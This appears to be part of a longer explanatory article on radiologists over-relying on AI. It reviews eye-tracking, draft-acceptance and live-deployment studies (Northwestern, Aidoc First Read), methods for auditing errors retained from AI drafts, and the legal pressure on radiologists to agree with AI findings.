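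Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second session. They would then have caught fewer cancers and recalled fewer healthy women even if the missing marks had no effect. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would show how much of the 32-point fall came from this change. Whatever the cause, many years of experience did not protect these readers from the AI's omissions, which fits the idea that experts resist false alarms more easily than omissions.

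The eye-tracking results point in the same direction, but the differences are much smaller. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03), a fall of about 6%. People examining an image usually make about three fixations a second, so the researchers probably counted only some fixations, such as those in particular areas or above a certain length. A reader could make 6% fewer fixations on a mammogram and still look directly at the cancer. A rise in the number of cancers that readers never looked at would be better evidence of a narrowed search.

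Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds versus 0.56). AuntMinnie reports this difference for the missed cancers, while the abstract by Taib and colleagues reports it for the false alarms, so it is hard to interpret.

Looking less can also be a good sign. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. But the same habit would harm patients whose cancer was in an area the AI had not marked.

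### Chest X-ray reports filled in by AI

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to draft reporting. It is the study of structured reporting that *Radiology* published in 2026. Eight readers reported 35 chest X-rays from intensive care three times: in free text, on a standard template, and on the same template prefilled by an AI model. The template asked for the severity of eight findings, such as fluid on each side of the chest. Four readers were novices, including two medical students, and the other four were residents with roughly two to four years' experience.

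| | Free text | Standard template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expert panel (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Average time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Fixation time on the X-ray, novices | 28.4 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| Fixation time on the X-ray, others | 8.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

With the AI's entries, the novices spent about half as long looking at the X-ray as they did with the standard template, but their agreement with the experts rose from 0.54 to 0.71. The AI may have helped them search efficiently, or they may have copied a model that was usually right. The drop in looking time was not statistically significant, but with only four novices this is weak evidence that nothing changed. The more experienced readers looked at the X-ray for about the same time in every condition.

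The template itself also changed where readers looked. With either version, they paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs, which the template did not cover. A reader could therefore miss a tumour at the top of a lung without lowering their accuracy score in this study, because the reference standard covered only the findings in the template.

The AI alone reached a kappa of 0.81. Readers would have matched that score by signing every AI entry unchanged, so on average their edits made the reports worse. Khoobi and colleagues suggest that distrust was the reason. They had told readers that the model was a "work in progress", and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it.

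Even so, the readers may have accepted most of the AI's errors, since doing worse than the AI does not rule out over-reliance. Khoobi and colleagues did not report results separately for right and wrong entries, but they could, because eight readers each assessed 35 X-rays for eight findings, which gives 2,240 entries to classify.

The three sessions always came in the same order, with at least two weeks between them. Khoobi and colleagues argue that memory had little effect, since accuracy barely rose between the first two sessions. Their argument is reasonable for accuracy, but practice could still explain some of the time saved.

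### What reading time can show

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a crossover study of 1,200 patients in which five radiologists read the X-rays once alone and once with each of four commercial AI tools. With AI, the radiologists were faster but no more accurate. They may have saved time without harming patients, or they may have gained accuracy where the AI was right and lost as much where it was wrong.

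Comparing how long readers spend on correct and wrong drafts of the same case would be more informative. Readers who check the text against the image should slow down when the two conflict, even if they eventually sign the draft. If readers spend equally long on both versions and accept most of the errors, they probably did not notice the conflicts.

Omissions are the exception, because a missing line gives a reader nothing to stop at. In the mammography study, the median reading time was 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas, according to AuntMinnie. Some of this difference may be because the images with more marks were more complicated. But if each mark prompts a look, readers will spend the least time on the images where an AI has missed everything. Readers could also spend less time on an X-ray when the draft calls it normal.

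### Drafts accepted without edits

In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues tracked how five radiologists edited drafts from KARA-CXR while reading 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. Over the study, the share of drafts the radiologists accepted without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

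Radiology Business reports that, over the whole study, the radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts unchanged for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. A higher share of normal X-rays in the later batches would therefore have raised the acceptance rate even if the radiologists had handled the drafts the same way throughout. But that share would have had to increase by about 34 percentage points to explain the whole 5.6-point rise, so a change in how the radiologists handled the drafts is more likely.

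They may have learned that the drafts were reliable, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. To find out which, researchers have to separate correct drafts from wrong ones. In this invented example, 80% of the drafts are correct, and either change in behaviour produces exactly the rise that Hong and colleagues found:

| | Start | End, with justified trust | End, with complacency |
|---|---|---|---|
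| Correct drafts accepted unchanged | 64% | 72% | 64% |
| Wrong drafts accepted unchanged | 17% | 13% | 45% |
| All drafts accepted unchanged | 54.6% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Wrong drafts signed unchanged, per 100 reports | 3.4 | 2.6 | 9.0 |

Readers with justified trust have learned to recognise good drafts and stopped making needless changes to them, while complacent readers treat good drafts as before but let more errors through. A study could tell these apart by planting errors of similar difficulty in every batch and giving each reader the cases in a different random order. It would also need to run for long enough, since a radiologist's behaviour may change more over a year of daily use than over 756 X-rays in an experiment.

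Hong and colleagues say that the rise in acceptance did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. They call for studies in clinical practice to test whether long exposure to AI drafts changes what radiologists will accept.

The amount of editing is also hard to interpret. Suppose a draft reads "Small left pleural effusion with no pneumothorax", but the fluid is on the right. A reader can correct this dangerous error by changing one of the seven words, "left", to "right". Rewriting the line as "There is a small left pleural effusion and no pneumothorax" takes four edits but leaves the error in place.

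Companies sometimes cite low edit counts as evidence of quality. One announcement on Business Wire reports "high acceptance among radiologists" based on the finding that 87% to 98% of AI results needed one or fewer clinically significant edits. This measure groups results that needed one significant edit with those that needed none, so a tool that made one significant error in every draft would score 100%, even though a single such error can harm a patient.

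### The Northwestern cohort

The most detailed evidence from live use comes from Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals based in Chicago. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists reported before they first used the tool. About four in five were chest X-rays. The average time to document a report fell by 15.5%, or 29 seconds.

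The comparison group, matched colleagues who did not use the tool, reported 10,897 X-rays before its introduction and the same number afterwards. Their speed did not change significantly, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain faster reporting among the tool's users.

The researchers checked accuracy in a much smaller sample of 800 reports. Half came from readings with drafts, about 3% of all such readings. Other radiologists rated the reports on a four-point scale without knowing which had started from drafts. The two sets showed no significant difference in accuracy and did not differ in the kinds of error.

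A sample of this size can rule out a large fall in accuracy but not a modest one. If 5% of reports in each group of 400 contained a serious error, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 3 percentage points either way. In the earlier invented study, wrong drafts led to 25 extra errors per 100 reports that had them. If one draft in ten were wrong, that would be 2.5 extra errors per 100 reports overall, which this review could easily miss. Correct drafts could also prevent enough errors to cancel out the extra ones.

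The researchers also counted addenda, the notes that radiologists attach to a signed report to correct a mistake, and found 16 without drafts and 17 with them. The counts are similar, but an addendum requires somebody to notice the error. In Aidoc's later comparison, specialists found discrepancies likely to matter in 3% to 5% of chest X-ray reports, while Northwestern's radiologists added corrections to little more than 0.1%. The hospitals and methods differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most errors never lead to an addendum.

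Another part of the study shows how over-reliance can go undetected in clinical data. The researchers tested whether they could use the text of the drafts to flag patients with an urgent, unexpected pneumothorax. According to the radiologists' final reports, 33 of 97,651 X-rays met the criteria, and the system flagged 24 of them. But if a draft had omitted a pneumothorax and the radiologist had signed the draft unchanged, the final report would have omitted it too. The researchers would then have counted the draft as correct.

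Drafts could also have prevented harm in this group. The researchers describe a patient whom an emergency department sent home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax. A senior radiologist found it later, and the hospital called the patient back after six hours. The system had identified the pneumothorax, but it was running in the background and sent no alerts.

Northwestern's system stored each draft and each signed report, so the researchers could go back to the 400 reviewed reports that began as drafts, list the errors in those drafts, and count how many remained in the signed versions. They acknowledge that they could not compare an edited draft with an independent report on the same X-ray, and suggest having two radiologists read each image.

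### Aidoc's First Read results

Aidoc, which makes First Read, released the results of its much larger comparison on 30 November 2026. Independent specialists rated the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER. According to Imaging Technology News, the specialists agreed with 97.0% of CT reports written with First Read and 94.5% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, they agreed with 96.2% of reports written with First Read and 93.9% of those written without it.

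Reviewers often disagree about RADPEER scores, but this is unlikely to have created the advantage for First Read. If reviewers were equally inconsistent about both sets of reports, that would tend to make the difference look smaller. It is still unclear why radiologists used First Read on some examinations and not others.

The published rates do not separate correct drafts from wrong ones, so they are of little use for measuring over-reliance. The specialists found important discrepancies in 2.4% of the signed reports. Suppose that 5% of the CT drafts contained an important error. Radiologists would then have accepted 48% of those errors if all the discrepancies came from the drafts, but none if all the discrepancies were their own mistakes. Both extremes are compatible with a 45% reduction in discrepancies compared with reports written without First Read.

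To settle this, Aidoc would have to compare the disputed reports with their drafts and also count the draft errors that radiologists corrected, because the denominator of the error acceptance rate includes both accepted and corrected errors.

### Why researchers can't plant errors in patient care

Planting errors in reports is riskier in a hospital than in a laboratory, where the reports don't guide treatment. A false "no pneumothorax" could delay a patient's treatment, and the patient would gain nothing from the risk. Researchers could have a second radiologist remove every planted error before anyone acted on the report, but that radiologist might also miss one. Even a short delay for this check could cause harm in an emergency, and some doctors act on a preliminary report before the final version arrives.

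A safer option is to add old cases to a radiologist's worklist. The patients' outcomes are already known, and the software can stop the new reports from entering their records. Researchers can then plant errors in the drafts and observe radiologists working with the usual interruptions and time pressure. The radiologists would have to agree in advance to receive occasional test cases, and the hospital would have to allow for the extra work. Radiologists may also recognise a test case if the date or the patient's history looks wrong.

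### Auditing the tool's own errors

A hospital can also study errors the tool makes by itself. The most dependable method is a blinded second reading, in which another radiologist reports a random sample of examinations without seeing the draft or the signed report. A panel then settles any disagreement. This costs more than having someone review the signed report, but it prevents the reviewer from anchoring on the existing text.

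The second readings make a retained-error audit possible, in which the hospital counts how many of the drafts' errors remain in the signed reports. To estimate the excess as well, it could have the tool write a draft for every examination but show the draft for only a random half:

| | Draft shown | Draft hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors in the drafts | 250 | 250 |
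| Same errors in the signed reports | 75 (30%) | 25 (10%) |

The excess in this invented example is 20 percentage points, measured without planting any errors. Hiding a draft is also easier to justify than falsifying one, because radiologists in most hospitals already work without drafts. Cusacovich and colleagues likewise ran their diagnostic AI unseen in some of the simulated consultations. Northwestern's model also wrote drafts for many more X-rays than the 11,980 that radiologists reported with it, but the hospital did not choose at random which drafts to hide.

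Finding every draft error would require reading 10,000 reports a second time. At Northwestern's average of 189 seconds for a report without AI, this would take about 525 hours. Reviewing a random fifth would take 105 hours and reveal about 50 draft errors in each half. The 95% interval for the excess would then run from about 5 to 35 points, or wider after allowing for differences between readers. A sample of this size could detect serious over-reliance but not measure it precisely.

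Hospitals can save time by reviewing some groups of reports more often, as long as they correct for this in the analysis. Obvious choices are unedited drafts that a radiologist signed very quickly and drafts that describe a change since an earlier scan that the radiologist never opened. Logs of time and edits can help hospitals find reports that are more likely to contain an error, even though they cannot prove that a reader was careless.

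### Audits that look for disagreement

Checking only the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree takes much less work, and it can find abnormalities the radiologist missed. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes an automatic check of more than 111,000 CT scans. It called for a manual review when the AI had flagged an abnormality, the radiologist had reported none, and the radiologist had not opened the AI's result. Only 46 scans met these conditions, and the AI was right in 26 of them.

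This check would not catch draft errors that the radiologist accepts. If a draft omits a blood clot and the radiologist signs it, the draft and the report agree, so no alert appears. A hospital could instead compare signed reports with a different AI model's output that the radiologist has not seen. That would catch some accepted errors, but two models can miss the same faint finding.

High agreement can therefore be a poor sign of safety. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that an Aidoc tool matched radiologists' interpretations on 97.8% of 32,501 scans for blood clots in the lungs. If radiologists had copied the tool every time, agreement would have been 100%. A review of the roughly 700 disagreements could show who was right, but any errors that the radiologists and the tool shared would be among the other 31,800 scans.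 To find those errors, at least some of the second readings have to come from scans where the radiologist and the tool agreed.

Follow-up can reveal errors that every reader missed. A later CT may show that a nodule was already visible, surgery may rule out appendicitis, or a biopsy may find cancer. The hospital can then compare the original draft with the signed report to see where the error began. This evidence comes late and only for patients who have more tests. A patient with a falsely reported pneumothorax will probably have another X-ray within days, but a missed nodule may not be found for years, and small errors may never be found. Follow-up is also more likely for patients whose reports mentioned a problem, which makes omissions look rarer than they are.

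### Legal pressure to agree with AI

Radiologists in clinical practice also have to consider who will be blamed if they overrule the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported on mock-jury experiments led by Michael Bernstein, who also ran the sham-AI study of chest X-rays. In one hypothetical lawsuit, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time. In another, the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% of jurors favored the patient's side. In both cases, jurors were more likely to favor the patient's side than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

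A radiologist who knows these results has a reason to accept a doubtful finding. Deleting a real pneumothorax from a draft could lead to a lawsuit that is hard to defend, while keeping a false one may lead only to another scan. Bernstein worries that doctors will order more unnecessary tests to protect themselves, and some readers in the aneurysm study said they might.

The same results could also give radiologists less reason to look for findings that a draft omits. If a radiologist signs an AI draft that reports a normal scan, and both missed a cancer, the AI's agreement may help the radiologist's legal defence. Agreeing with the AI would then be legally safer whether the AI has invented a finding or missed one.

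Laboratory studies leave out this pressure, so they may underestimate how often radiologists accept false alarms in practice. The size of the effect is unknown, because the experiments measured mock jurors' decisions, not radiologists'. Responsibility for a real patient could also make radiologists check more carefully than in an experiment. A survey of radiologists' legal worries would help, particularly if researchers could compare the answers with how often the same radiologists delete invented findings.

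Some of the pressure may be avoidable. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk. A hospital that audits its drafts would have its own error rates to show a jury. But the audit requires it to keep the original drafts, and a patient's lawyer could use one to show that a radiologist had deleted a correct finding. The American Medical Association wants new laws that protect doctors when an AI product harms a patient. Such laws would reduce over-reliance most if they also protected doctors who had good reason to overrule the AI but turned out to be wrong.
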